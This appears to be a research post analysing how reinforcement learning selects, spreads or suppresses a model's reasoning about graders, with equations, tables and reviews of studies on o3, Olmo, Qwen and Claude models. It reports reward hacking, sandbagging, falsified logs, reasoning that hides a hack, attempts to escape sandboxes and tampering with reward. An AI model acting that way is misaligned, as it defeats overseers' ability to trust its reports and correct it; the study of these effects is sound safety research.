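Even with a fixed number of rollouts, transfer makes the direction of the push more reliable. Suppose a run the size of R1-Zero's divides its 5.3 million rollouts equally among 1,000 different tasks. The remark about the output format has a base rate of 1 in 10,000 on every task and raises the pass rate from 25% to 30%. It appears about 530 times in the whole run but only 0.53 times per task. If each occurrence also passes on a share c of its push to every other task, the signal-to-noise ratio on a single task is multiplied by

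[1 + c(N − 1)] / √(1 + c²(N − 1))

| Share of the push that reaches each other task | Expected push on one task, relative to no transfer | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 101 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 2.7 |

With 10% transfer, the direction of the push is almost as reliable as with complete transfer, because the errors from a thousand tasks largely cancel. But the push is ten times smaller, so the remark would take much longer to become common.

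A trick that works on only one task, with the same base rate there, has a 59% chance of never appearing during the run. To reach a ratio of 2.7 with 0.53 expected occurrences, it would need a reward gap of about 1.6, which is impossible when rewards are either 0 or 1.

The remark still has to compete with all such tricks together. If every task has its own trick, about 410 of the 1,000 tasks will produce theirs at least once. When a trick raises the pass rate by 50 percentage points, a single appearance may reinforce it strongly. If the trick then becomes common on that task, the remark may no longer raise the pass rate there.

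Transfer also averages good and bad effects. If the remark adds 5 points on 600 tasks and subtracts 5 points on the other 400, the average gap is only 1 point. With complete transfer, the ratio drops to about 0.5, and the remark may spread to tasks where it lowers the reward.

### What else transfers

A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably generalises well too. This considerably weakens the link between diversity and reward-seeking. If all three quantities transfer equally well between identical tasks, adding tasks multiplies every learnability by the same factor, so training reaches the same outcome sooner. More tasks help a thought about the grader only if that thought transfers better than the skills it competes with.

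Ordinary skills transfer to some extent. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on collections of automatically scored tasks and tested them on 50 other kinds of task. Adding more kinds of task to the training improved every model's results, but adding more problems of the same kinds was not enough. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that a model began to solve a hard search problem after training on a mixture that included easier versions. The paper suggests that the model had learned skills such as exploring each branch in turn.

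The same commenter wanted the model to include a penalty for learning each skill. This would favour reward-seeking if one general habit could replace hundreds of local ones. But if reasoning about the grader only works alongside the local skill, learning both would incur a larger penalty than learning the local skill alone.

Meinke lists several other simplifications, including sorting rollouts into two classes, representing reward-seeking on each task with a single number, and assuming that transfers from different tasks add up. Using only two classes is a particular problem for sentences about the grader, because training can reinforce one thought and discourage another in the same class, and these effects can cancel.

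Experiments on whether thoughts transfer give mixed results. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with the opening sentences "I am Alice" and "I am Bob", transfer was complete. "I am Alice" also took over on a second type of prompt that was not used in the reinforcement learning. There it led to a refusal, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The two types of prompt had the same questions and differed only in a label, so transfer was about as easy as possible. Transfer was also common in the puzzle study by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where most runs that learned to switch tools did so for every obstacle.

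In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used a more varied set of tasks, training two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Both models also hacked more on unfamiliar tasks, but the increase was uneven, and it was clearest where the task resembled the training tasks or the scoring was obvious. Yudelson and Ivanov expected a general drive to seek reward to produce fairly even increases, so they concluded that the models had mostly learned a collection of strategies. They also mention that the training tasks may have been too similar. Nearly all of them involved software engineering, so the result doesn't rule out Meinke's prediction for a much broader mixture.

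The amount of transfer also depends on the model. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, EleutherAI found that a tendency to hack transferred between coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. A set of tasks large enough for one model family may therefore be too small for another.

Transfer also depends on similarity, as Meinke's simulations assume. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their study with Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Training required two kinds of shortcut, and the model then applied both correctly on new circuits. It also used a third, closely related shortcut that training had never required on 7 of the 9 circuits where that shortcut applied. It used a fourth, with a different structure, on none of 11 circuits.

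Meinke suggests testing the model directly by building tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, and using fine-tuning to raise the base rate of that reasoning. Researchers could then train on one task at a time, measure how far the reasoning and the local skills carry over to the other tasks, and check whether training on more tasks lowers the base rate needed for take-off. Meinke thinks existing training runs would be less useful because it is too hard to isolate any one assumption in them.

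### When different thoughts earn the same reward

Meinke's work builds on the behavioral selection model of Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris. In this model, a pattern of thought gains influence if the actions it leads to cause training to reinforce it. A desire for reward, a hidden long-term goal and a collection of task-specific habits could all lead to the same highly rewarded actions. The reward gap between them would then be zero, and which one dominates would depend on other factors, such as how common each was at the start. The model gives a reason to care about base rates, but it has no growth equations, so it cannot predict how rare a thought can be and still spread. A commenter on *Physics of RL* credits the post with adding learnability, meaning that one pattern may gain on another because its results improve faster.

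Geodesic simulated a case with equal rewards, in which an "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern of thought succeed equally often on the training task but behave differently elsewhere. The pattern that was more common at the start came to dominate, as the proof by Barzdukas and colleagues for plain gradient ascent would predict. Runs with different starting shares looked identical in rewards and task completion rates throughout training, and their differences appeared only on other tasks.

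It is an open question whether a language model's reasoning divides into such separate patterns. Geodesic proposes testing this with a harmless habit that has no effect on reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in the reasoning. Researchers would fine-tune copies of a model so that each shows the habit in a different share of rollouts, run the same reinforcement learning on each copy, and measure how often the habit appears afterwards.

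## How a sentence can spread or vanish without any reward gap

A habit with no effect on reward, such as calling bugs "goblins", can still become more or less common during training, either by chance or because of parts of the training algorithm that do not depend on the score. A rise in a sentence's frequency therefore does not prove that rewards selected it.

### Drift

When the reward gap is zero, the expected push is zero, but each appearance of the sentence still gets the advantage of its rollout. On a task with a 50% pass rate, that advantage is about +0.5 or −0.5, and the positive and negative values rarely cancel exactly. *Drift* is the resulting change in the sentence's frequency.

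In the one-parameter model, the push from one rollout has a standard deviation of σ√(q(1 − q)). Suppose that, for a sentence that appears in half of all rollouts, this noise typically moves the log-odds by 1, up or down, over a run. With the same step size and plain gradient ascent, the log-odds of rarer sentences move much less.

| Base rate | Typical change in log-odds | Typical range at the end of the run |
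|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27% to 73% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.82% to 1.22% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.0098% to 0.0102% |

A common sentence can therefore wander a long way, while a rare one hardly moves.

If an update instead reweights whole rollouts in proportion to their advantages, a rare sentence fluctuates much more relative to its base rate, but it still seldom becomes common. Its average rate across runs stays at 0.01%, so at most one run in 5,000 can end with the sentence in at least half of all rollouts. That bound applies to a sentence chosen in advance. Someone who searched 50,000 unrelated, equally rare phrases for increases might find as many as ten that had become common by chance.

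### Clipping favours what is already common

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 with 50% probability, whatever it contained. Before training, 65% of the model's answers to 500 test problems included Python code, written as part of its reasoning although it could not run the code. Under random rewards, this share gradually rose to 95.6%. Accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Before training, 61% of answers with code were right, compared with 35% of those without, so a shift towards code could raise accuracy even though the rewards did not depend on either.

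The share also reached about 90% when the researchers rewarded any boxed answer or particular wrong answers. Those results are weaker evidence of growth without a reward gap, because code may correlate with such rewards.

Other model families did not show the effect. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code before training, and training did not introduce it. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B already used code in 98% of its answers, but was less accurate with code than without it.

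Shao and colleagues attribute the spread of code to clipping, which can stop a very common token's probability from falling further but cannot stop it from rising. With a limit of 20% in each direction, a token whose probability starts at 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 can reach its lower limit at 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible for a probability.

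Random rewards produce no expected change in a token's probability while it stays within the clipping limits. Outside them, clipping removes updates that would move the probability further away and keeps those that bring it back. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same result for coin-flip rewards. This bias arises only when the same batch is used for several sizeable updates. *Rate or Fate?* derives that clipping doesn't affect the main trend when steps are small compared with the limits.

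To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping and, separately, changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. Neither change reproduced the steady growth in code use. But the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, which could itself have kept them stable. The runs without clipping varied enormously between random seeds, and some became very accurate, as would be expected if a habit that starts at 65% were drifting.

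Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards using four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which stay close to the true policy gradient, left accuracy flat. RLOO is REINFORCE with the mean reward of the other rollouts as its baseline, and REBEL approximates the natural gradient. GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, changed accuracy considerably. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO came to favour whichever was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE had no such tendency.

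Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. Normalisation is an unlikely cause here. With coin-flip rewards, the advantages are still symmetric around zero after GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, so the division introduces no bias on average.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping explains the accuracy gains. When they repeated the random-reward training, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it looks, because under random rewards the larger part has no consistent direction. Its sum over n updates grows with √n, whereas a consistent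 bias grows with n. A bias 17 times smaller could therefore match it after about 290 updates. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch, so their runs would reach that point in fewer than 40 steps.

There is firmer evidence that clipping makes a model's text less varied. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the two clipping limits and found that the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. With both limits at 20%, the upper limit had the larger effect, and random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models.

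Entropy stayed roughly constant in a network with random initial weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, whereas a pretrained model usually has one dominant next token. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the likeliest token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training. Park and colleagues also copied a partly trained model and its AdamW optimizer state, then changed only the clipping in the next update. The two clipping limits again had opposite effects, so the result does not depend on an idealised optimizer.

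Overall, the evidence favours the broader account of Oertell and colleagues, in which the algorithm itself produces the change. Clipping makes training favour text that is already common, which fits the spread of code in a model that used it 65% of the time. Whether accuracy then rises depends on what the model already tends to do and, to a large extent, on chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, describes the cause of the accuracy gains as an open question. One rival explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the test set, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Memorised answers could explain the higher scores, but they less obviously explain the increased use of Python.

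Clipping will not make the remark about the output format common, because its opening words are rare and soon reach the upper clipping limit. The remark could still become more common along with the text around it. If it occurred only in answers with code, a rise in such answers from 65% to 95.6% would make it almost 50% more common.

Clipping might also help a remark that became common because of a reward gap that has since closed, depending on where the remark can appear. If the model has a 3% chance of starting the remark at each of 100 points, about 95% of rollouts contain it. But its opening words are still unlikely at each point, so clipping affects them as it does other rare words.

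### The pull towards the starting model

The penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model, often the one from which training started, usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a sentence whose rate has changed from q₀ to q, it equals

q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

If the penalty has weight β, the expected push on the sentence's log-odds θ becomes

q(1 − q)[Δ − β(θ − θ₀)]

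where θ₀ is the starting value. With no reward gap, the penalty pulls the sentence back to its old base rate, whether drift has made it more common or less common.

With a constant gap, the sentence stops spreading once its log-odds have risen by Δ/β. For a gap of 0.05 and a β of 0.02, that multiplies the odds by about 12. A sentence that started in 0.01% of rollouts would level off at about 0.12%. To reach half of all rollouts, it would need a gap of about 0.18. These figures assume that training does not rescale the reward.

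The same pull can separate a thought from the act it describes. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used open models to repeat an Anthropic study of reward hacking. The programming problems were very hard, but a program could pass the tests in three illegitimate ways, such as exiting with a success code before the tests ran. The prompt described these hacks and asked the model not to use them.

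The models still learned to hack. When the Olmo 3 models were trained with a penalty (β = 0.02), their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, but they then hacked. Without the penalty, their reasoning mentioned the hack more often. The 7-billion-parameter model hacked at similar rates with and without the penalty. Golechha and colleagues compared only two pairs of runs and did not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

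A follow-up by UK AISI in June found the same pattern in three pairs of runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the reasoning did not match the output in about 70% of rollouts without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

The researchers' main explanation is that passing the tests strongly rewards the hack, while thinking about the hack earns nothing extra if the model can write it without that thought. The penalty then pulls the reasoning back towards that of the starting model, which tried to solve the problem. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the final code, the mismatch fell by about half. The pull on the reasoning seems to matter, but it cannot be the only cause, especially since Qwen's reasoning usually failed to match its output even without a penalty.

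In principle, the penalty could also have the opposite effect. The starting model is unlikely to produce a sudden hack after honest reasoning, so a model could reduce that part of the penalty by mentioning the hack first. The result depends on whether the unusual reasoning or the unexpected code adds more to the penalty.

For anyone counting grader-directed sentences, this means that the count can fall while the behaviour they describe becomes more common.

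### When training drops the reasoning altogether

A grader-directed sentence also disappears if the model stops writing out its reasoning. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, drawn from five families. They compared a reward that required reasoning followed by an answer with one that accepted several formats, including an answer alone. With the flexible reward, every run converged on answers without reasoning, under all three training algorithms.

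Models trained to reason first were more accurate than models trained to use the shorter format in 21 of 24 comparisons across models and test sets. The largest difference was 8.2 percentage points, for Gemma-3 12B on grade-school arithmetic.

Sanyal and colleagues describe this as a preference for the simplest rewarded behaviour. In a related experiment, they rewarded three formats of increasing complexity, each containing the simpler ones. The models learned the simplest format first, and largely kept to that order even when the most complex one earned four times as much reward.

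The covariance formula can account for this without a special preference for simplicity. Suppose a simple format appears in 20% of rollouts and raises the reward by 1, while a complex one appears in 0.1% and raises it by 4. The expected pushes are 0.16 and 0.004, so the simple format gains 40 times as much at first. A model may also make fewer formatting mistakes when it writes only an answer, which would create a reward gap in favour of omitting the reasoning, so the loss of reasoning is not a clear example of change without selection. But a remark about the tests would vanish with the rest of the reasoning even if its own reward gap were zero or positive.

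Drift is an unlikely explanation because the same outcome recurred in every run. The models also had to move far from their starting point to reach it, which they could do only if the divergence penalty was weak enough. A strong penalty can therefore preserve reasoning in general while suppressing unusual thoughts within it.

### Random rewards as a control

The most direct way to separate selection from these other forces is to repeat the run with uninformative rewards. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as diagnostic controls. If a sentence spreads equally in both runs, its growth is not evidence of a reward gap.

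Code became more common when Shao and colleagues used correct rewards, but random rewards had a similar effect, so that rise alone does not show that code was selected. The differences between the two cases are more informative. With correct rewards, code use rose much faster and later fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language, whereas with random rewards it rose gradually and did not fall afterwards.

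Shuffling the real rewards within each group is a better control than assigning rewards by coin flip. On very hard prompts, most groups contain no success and contribute nothing to the update, whereas coin flips would make nearly every group contribute and add far more noise. Shuffling keeps the number of successes in each group and changes only which rollouts get the credit. If part of the reward is for format, as in the experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, a developer can shuffle the correctness scores and leave the format scores unchanged to see what the format reward does by itself.

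One control run with shuffled rewards is not enough, because drift differs from run to run. If the sentence rises from 0.01% to 0.05% with real rewards, it takes several shuffled runs to show how often chance produces a rise that large. A model trained on shuffled rewards also does not improve at the task, so its pass rates stay lower than in the real run, and clipping may affect different tokens. These differences grow during training, but starting short shuffled runs from successive checkpoints of the real run reduces them.

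A shuffled run can still miss forces that act only in combination with real rewards. In the UK AISI experiments, shuffled rewards would not teach a model the hacks, so a shuffled run could not show that the penalty separates hacks from thoughts about them. Detecting that effect requires two runs that both use real rewards and differ only in the penalty.

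## Thoughts about graders in real training runs

Studies of frontier training runs report how often models wrote about graders at different points in training. They do not report whether rollouts with such thoughts scored higher than others on the same prompt, and none includes a run with shuffled rewards. The evidence that rewards selected these thoughts is therefore indirect.

### The rise during o3's training

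Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, a stage that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. An automated monitor checked the model's reasoning for metagaming at successive checkpoints, and the share it flagged rose on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. OpenAI also tracked a narrower thought, that the task is a test of alignment. The rate of this thought rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although this stage of training included no such tests, and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks.

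If the training tasks resembled the engineering tasks, where the rate was zero, o3 almost never wrote during training that it was taking an alignment test, so rewards had almost nothing to reinforce. The rise from 2% to 20.6% would then be a side effect of some other change. Rewards could more plausibly have selected for metagaming in general, because it did occur on engineering tasks.

Longer reasoning does not explain the rise. In a test called Log Falsification, the model must record values that exceed a required threshold and can avoid penalties by falsifying them. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same.

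The rise depended on the incentive in the prompt. In one question-answering test, the prompt tells the model that scoring above some threshold will block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation became much more common in this test during training, but not when OpenAI reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. If training had made words like "evaluation" more likely everywhere, both versions should have shown the rise. The difference fits a push from training that depends on the preceding text. But o3 was not trained on this test, so the result cannot show what reward followed the thought during training.

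o3 also did not become significantly better at telling evaluations from real use when researchers asked it about transcripts afterwards. OpenAI suggests that training may have changed how readily the model raises the subject, and not how well it recognises a test.

The wording changed too. Terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on, but later became more common and more often referred to some form of oversight outside the story of the task. The researchers had to read many samples manually to find these terms. A search for ordinary wordings would have missed many late examples and made the rise look smaller than it was.

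The rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments, so metagaming probably did not spread mainly because it produced successful hacks. It could still have raised rewards through honest work, for example if a guess about hidden tests led the model to check more cases. Or it may have had little effect on the model's actions. In another test, the model could give a safety board a false copy of answers it had submitted elsewhere. Over training, o3 considered more and more hypotheses about what was rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions had no significant net change.

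OpenAI saw the same kind of rise in more recent runs, which makes a chance fluctuation in a single run an unlikely explanation.

### Changes between the late checkpoint and deployment

After this stage, o3 went through further training, including safety training. Metagaming then changed in different directions on different tests.

| Test | Late checkpoint | Deployed o3 | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
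| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | × 0.85 |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | ÷ 44 |
| Sandbagging QA (the test with the deployment threshold) | 23.5% | 54.5% | × 3.9 |

A single base rate for "thoughts about the grader" would hide these differences. They also show that a model's motives are hard to infer from the count. In Log Falsification, the thoughts became rarer and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI considers that the model may now behave well for the intended reasons, or that it may have learned not to write these thoughts down. In the sandbagging test, the misaligned action is to underperform on purpose, and its rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

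These thoughts are far rarer in ordinary use. In samples of real usage, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The samples came from different models, so the rates are not directly comparable with each other or with those in the table. Still, a thought that appears in half of all rollouts on one kind of prompt can apparently appear in only one in several thousand on another, and only the rate on the training prompts enters the formula for the push.

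### Whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models opposite beliefs about the grader. For each belief, they trained a model on roughly 4,600 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treat the belief as fact. The documents describe only what graders, users or others prefer, not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

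Instilling one belief at a time did not work. When the documents claimed that one party preferred a certain coding style, models inferred that other parties wanted it too. Each set of documents therefore gives the grader and a second party, such as OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. A second copy of the model learns the same preferences with the parties swapped. For a coding style f, the measure is

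grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party does not) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f and the grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The grader gap is separate from the reward gap Δ.

The researchers also applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

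| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, with falsified reports, gave a similar result.

For coding style, the researchers trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task. During reinforcement learning, the average gap grew whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict. It changed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, so training did not simply make o3 follow any preference it had read about. However, the growth varied across tasks, and the evidence for it was weak on some of them.

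Part of the growth may come from better recall of the instilled preferences. On ten of the tasks, among the fifth of rollouts with the longest reasoning, the late checkpoint mentioned these preferences in about 11% and the early one in about 1%. The growth remained when the researchers kept only rollouts that recalled the preferences correctly, but this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's rollouts on each of the ten tasks, so the check is rather weak.

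The growth came during reinforcement learning, but in only one run, with no comparison run on different rewards. The link to reward is clearer in two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on coding tasks whose tests the models could edit. On one coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Rewards favoured cheating in both models, but sensitivity to the grader increased far more in gpt-oss-120b.

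On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, 30–32% of o3's transcripts contained stated reasoning about graders, and 39–42% ended in an action that seemed aimed at a grader. Neither measure rose consistently from the early to the late checkpoint, although metagaming and the grader gap both did. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the early checkpoint often followed it more than the late one.

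Their most likely explanation is that late checkpoints reason so much about what a test might be measuring that their stated aims become hard to connect to their actions. In one example, the model writes that the grader prefers double quotes and that the test may reward deference to OpenAI, then uses single quotes. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can reason about oversight and still act against the grader's preferences.

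Sentences about the grader can lead to opposite actions, which complicates any attempt to apply the covariance formula. For example, "I should do what the grader wants" and "this stated grader may be a trap" could have reward gaps of opposite sign, which would cancel in a total.

### Changing the rewards during a run

Nobody outside OpenAI can see what would have happened to o3 under different rewards. Beigi and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on a much smaller scale, in their experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and incomplete programming tests. Three scores rose before exploitation. The score for judging correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, the score for predicting what the tests would accept at about step 47, and the score for explaining an exploit at about step 103. Frequent exploitation began at about step 164.

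The scores also helped predict exploitation. Some checkpoints exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of rollouts but scored highly on all three questions. Twenty steps later, this group's average exploit rate was 37%.

At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they closed two of the three kinds of exploit, the remaining kind grew to 85–91% of exploits. The model's ability to explain that kind of exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. When they switched to complete tests, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. These results are strong evidence that rewards selected the exploits, because the copies started from the same model and their behaviour changed with the rewards.

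The evidence about the underlying knowledge is less clear. After the switch to complete tests, the share of known exploits about which the model could answer all three questions well stayed near its earlier level of 74%, ending at 71%. This is what we would expect with the reward gap closed. When the faulty tests returned, the model took 22 steps to resume frequent exploitation, compared with 164 steps when training started from the original model.

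With random rewards, the same share fell towards 15% over 70 steps. Random rewards make the expected reward gap zero, which predicts no systematic fall, so the loss of informative rewards does not by itself explain the drop. Random updates may have damaged the model's ability to answer the questions, or a penalty for moving away from the starting model may have pulled it back. The random rewards began after the knowledge had spread, so this branch cannot show whether the knowledge would have emerged without informative rewards. A random-reward branch from the first steps would test that.

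The model's written reasoning left out nearly a third of the exploit mechanisms it could explain when questioned, so these scores cannot be used to estimate how often a sentence appears in that reasoning.

### The closest measurements of a reward gap

Beigi and colleagues came close to measuring a reward gap when they removed knowledge about the tests from the model's internal activity. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, and more solutions failed the faulty tests. Coding accuracy without those tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing random directions reduced exploitation less. These results suggest that this knowledge was helping the model earn rewards.

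Højmark and colleagues cite a similar result for a frontier model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training, and steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is probably the closest that published evidence comes to showing a reward gap in a frontier run. But the steering targeted an internal representation, not a written sentence, and steering can lower reward simply by disrupting the model.

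Counting sentences about the grader can miss thoughts that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, describes a tendency to reason about how outputs will be graded, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite its finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. If the unwritten thought helps as much as the written one, some rollouts without the sentence get the same benefit, and comparing them with rollouts that contain it would underestimate the value of the thought. The underestimate would be slight if the unwritten thought occurs in 5% of the rollouts without the sentence.

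### A habit that spread between tasks

A thought can also spread to tasks where it has never been rewarded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that did not mention a reviewer. It traced the habit to training environments whose prompts did include one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before resuming.

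Anthropic treats the notes as a sign of reward hacking, so rewards had probably reinforced them where the prompts mentioned a reviewer. On the other tasks, the notes may have had no reward gap. Anything that read the code or the reply could see the notes, so they could affect a score more directly than a sentence in the reasoning could. But the case confirms that text addressed to a grader can transfer between tasks in a frontier run, which is an assumption of Meinke's model of reward-seeking.

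Anthropic also tested what happens when many tasks reward cheating. It trained a large Claude model on 80 of its real training environments, all of which models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model was strongly motivated to achieve high scores. In simulated tests, it tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In the cybersecurity simulations, it misbehaved more than the same model had before this training and more than several public Claude models.

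The before-and-after comparison shows that this training caused the change, but not how much came from the opportunities to cheat and how much from additional reinforcement learning of any kind. A matched run on 80 environments without those opportunities could separate the two effects. The comparison also measures a broad disposition, which could have grown through many different thoughts and habits.

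### Which reward gaps could explain the rise in o3

OpenAI has not published the length of o3's run, its group sizes, or how often the relevant thoughts occurred on training prompts. Given some assumptions, the growth equations can still provide a rough estimate of the reward gap that would be needed.

Suppose that a thought about the grader rises from 2% to 20.6% of rollouts on the training tasks. These are the measured rates for stated awareness of alignment tests, used here only to set the size of the rise. Suppose also that each step uses 1,000 rollouts, half of all rollouts pass and the gap stays constant. As before, assume that an exploit with a 1% base rate and a gap of 0.8 reaches half of all rollouts in 100 steps, which sets the speed of learning. The table also includes a starting rate of 0.01%, because the thought may have been much rarer in training than on alignment tests.

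| Assumed starting rate | Assumed steps | Gap for a reliable direction | Gap for the full rise, natural gradient | Gap for the full rise, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 | impossible |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.014 | impossible |

The third column gives the gap at which the signal-to-noise ratio reaches 2 if the base rate stays constant. This figure is too high for a thought that spreads. The last two columns come from the growth equations. For example, under the natural gradient, the exploit's log-odds rise by 4.6 for an accumulated gap of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Going from 2% to 20.6% raises the log-odds by 2.54, which takes an accumulated gap of about 44, or 0.0044 per step over 10,000 steps. "Impossible" means that the required gap is above 0.5, the most a rare thought can add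 when half of all rollouts already pass.

If the thought started at 2%, an advantage of 0.004, or four more successes per thousand rollouts, would have been enough. Even after the thought had spread to 20.6% of rollouts, this advantage would have raised the overall pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice in a reward curve. The very low rate of successful hacking is therefore compatible with selection, because the thought could produce an advantage this small by occasionally helping with honest work.

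If the thought started at 0.01%, whether a run could produce the rise depends on how the optimizer treats rare text. Neither run could produce it under the plain gradient. Under the natural gradient, a 10,000-step run could produce it with a gap of 0.014, though sampling noise early in the run might remove the thought before it spread.

The required gap is an average over the training tasks if the thought transfers fully between them. If the thought adds 4 percentage points on a tenth of the tasks and nothing on the rest, the average gap is 0.004. Flawed environments could be one source of such an advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. If only half of the rise in log-odds carried over from the training tasks to the alignment tests, the gaps needed under the natural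 gradient would double.

Under these assumptions, chance alone is unlikely to have produced a rise this large. With a zero gap and a starting rate of 2%, sampling noise would typically move the log-odds over 10,000 steps by about 0.3 under the plain gradient and 0.65 under the natural gradient, but the rise requires a change of 2.54. Noise from other text that shares weights with the thought would add to this movement, but it should not move the log-odds in the same direction across repeated runs.

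The speed of learning is the weakest assumption. If o3's training changed the model ten times more slowly per step, the gaps in the last two columns would be ten times as large. A run with a 2% starting rate and 1,000 steps would then need a gap of about 0.4, which is hardly plausible for a passing thought about a grader.

### Other ways the rate could have risen

A small gap would be enough, but there may not have been one. Transfer from related text is a serious alternative explanation. Programming prompts often mention tests that the code has to pass, and thinking about those tests is part of doing the task well. Rewards could reinforce that reasoning, and shared weights could then make the model speculate about hidden tests or overseers where the prompt mentions none. Anthropic's notes to "the reviewer" spread in much this way. If transfer explains the rise, rewards would still have caused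 it, but by reinforcing a different sentence.

A shared cause is just as plausible. Training may have made o3 look more thoroughly for unstated requirements, which would raise its pass rate and also produce thoughts about how someone will check the work. The roughly constant length of the reasoning in Log Falsification does not rule this out, because a model can become more thorough without writing more.

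Greater general awareness fits the evidence less well. If o3 had simply learned more about how developers train and test models, it should have become better at telling tests from real use, but it did not improve significantly. That check depends on how well o3 answers when asked, so it could miss other gains in awareness. The effect of the deployment threshold suggests that training changed when the model thinks about evaluation, which a general gain in knowledge would not explain by itself.

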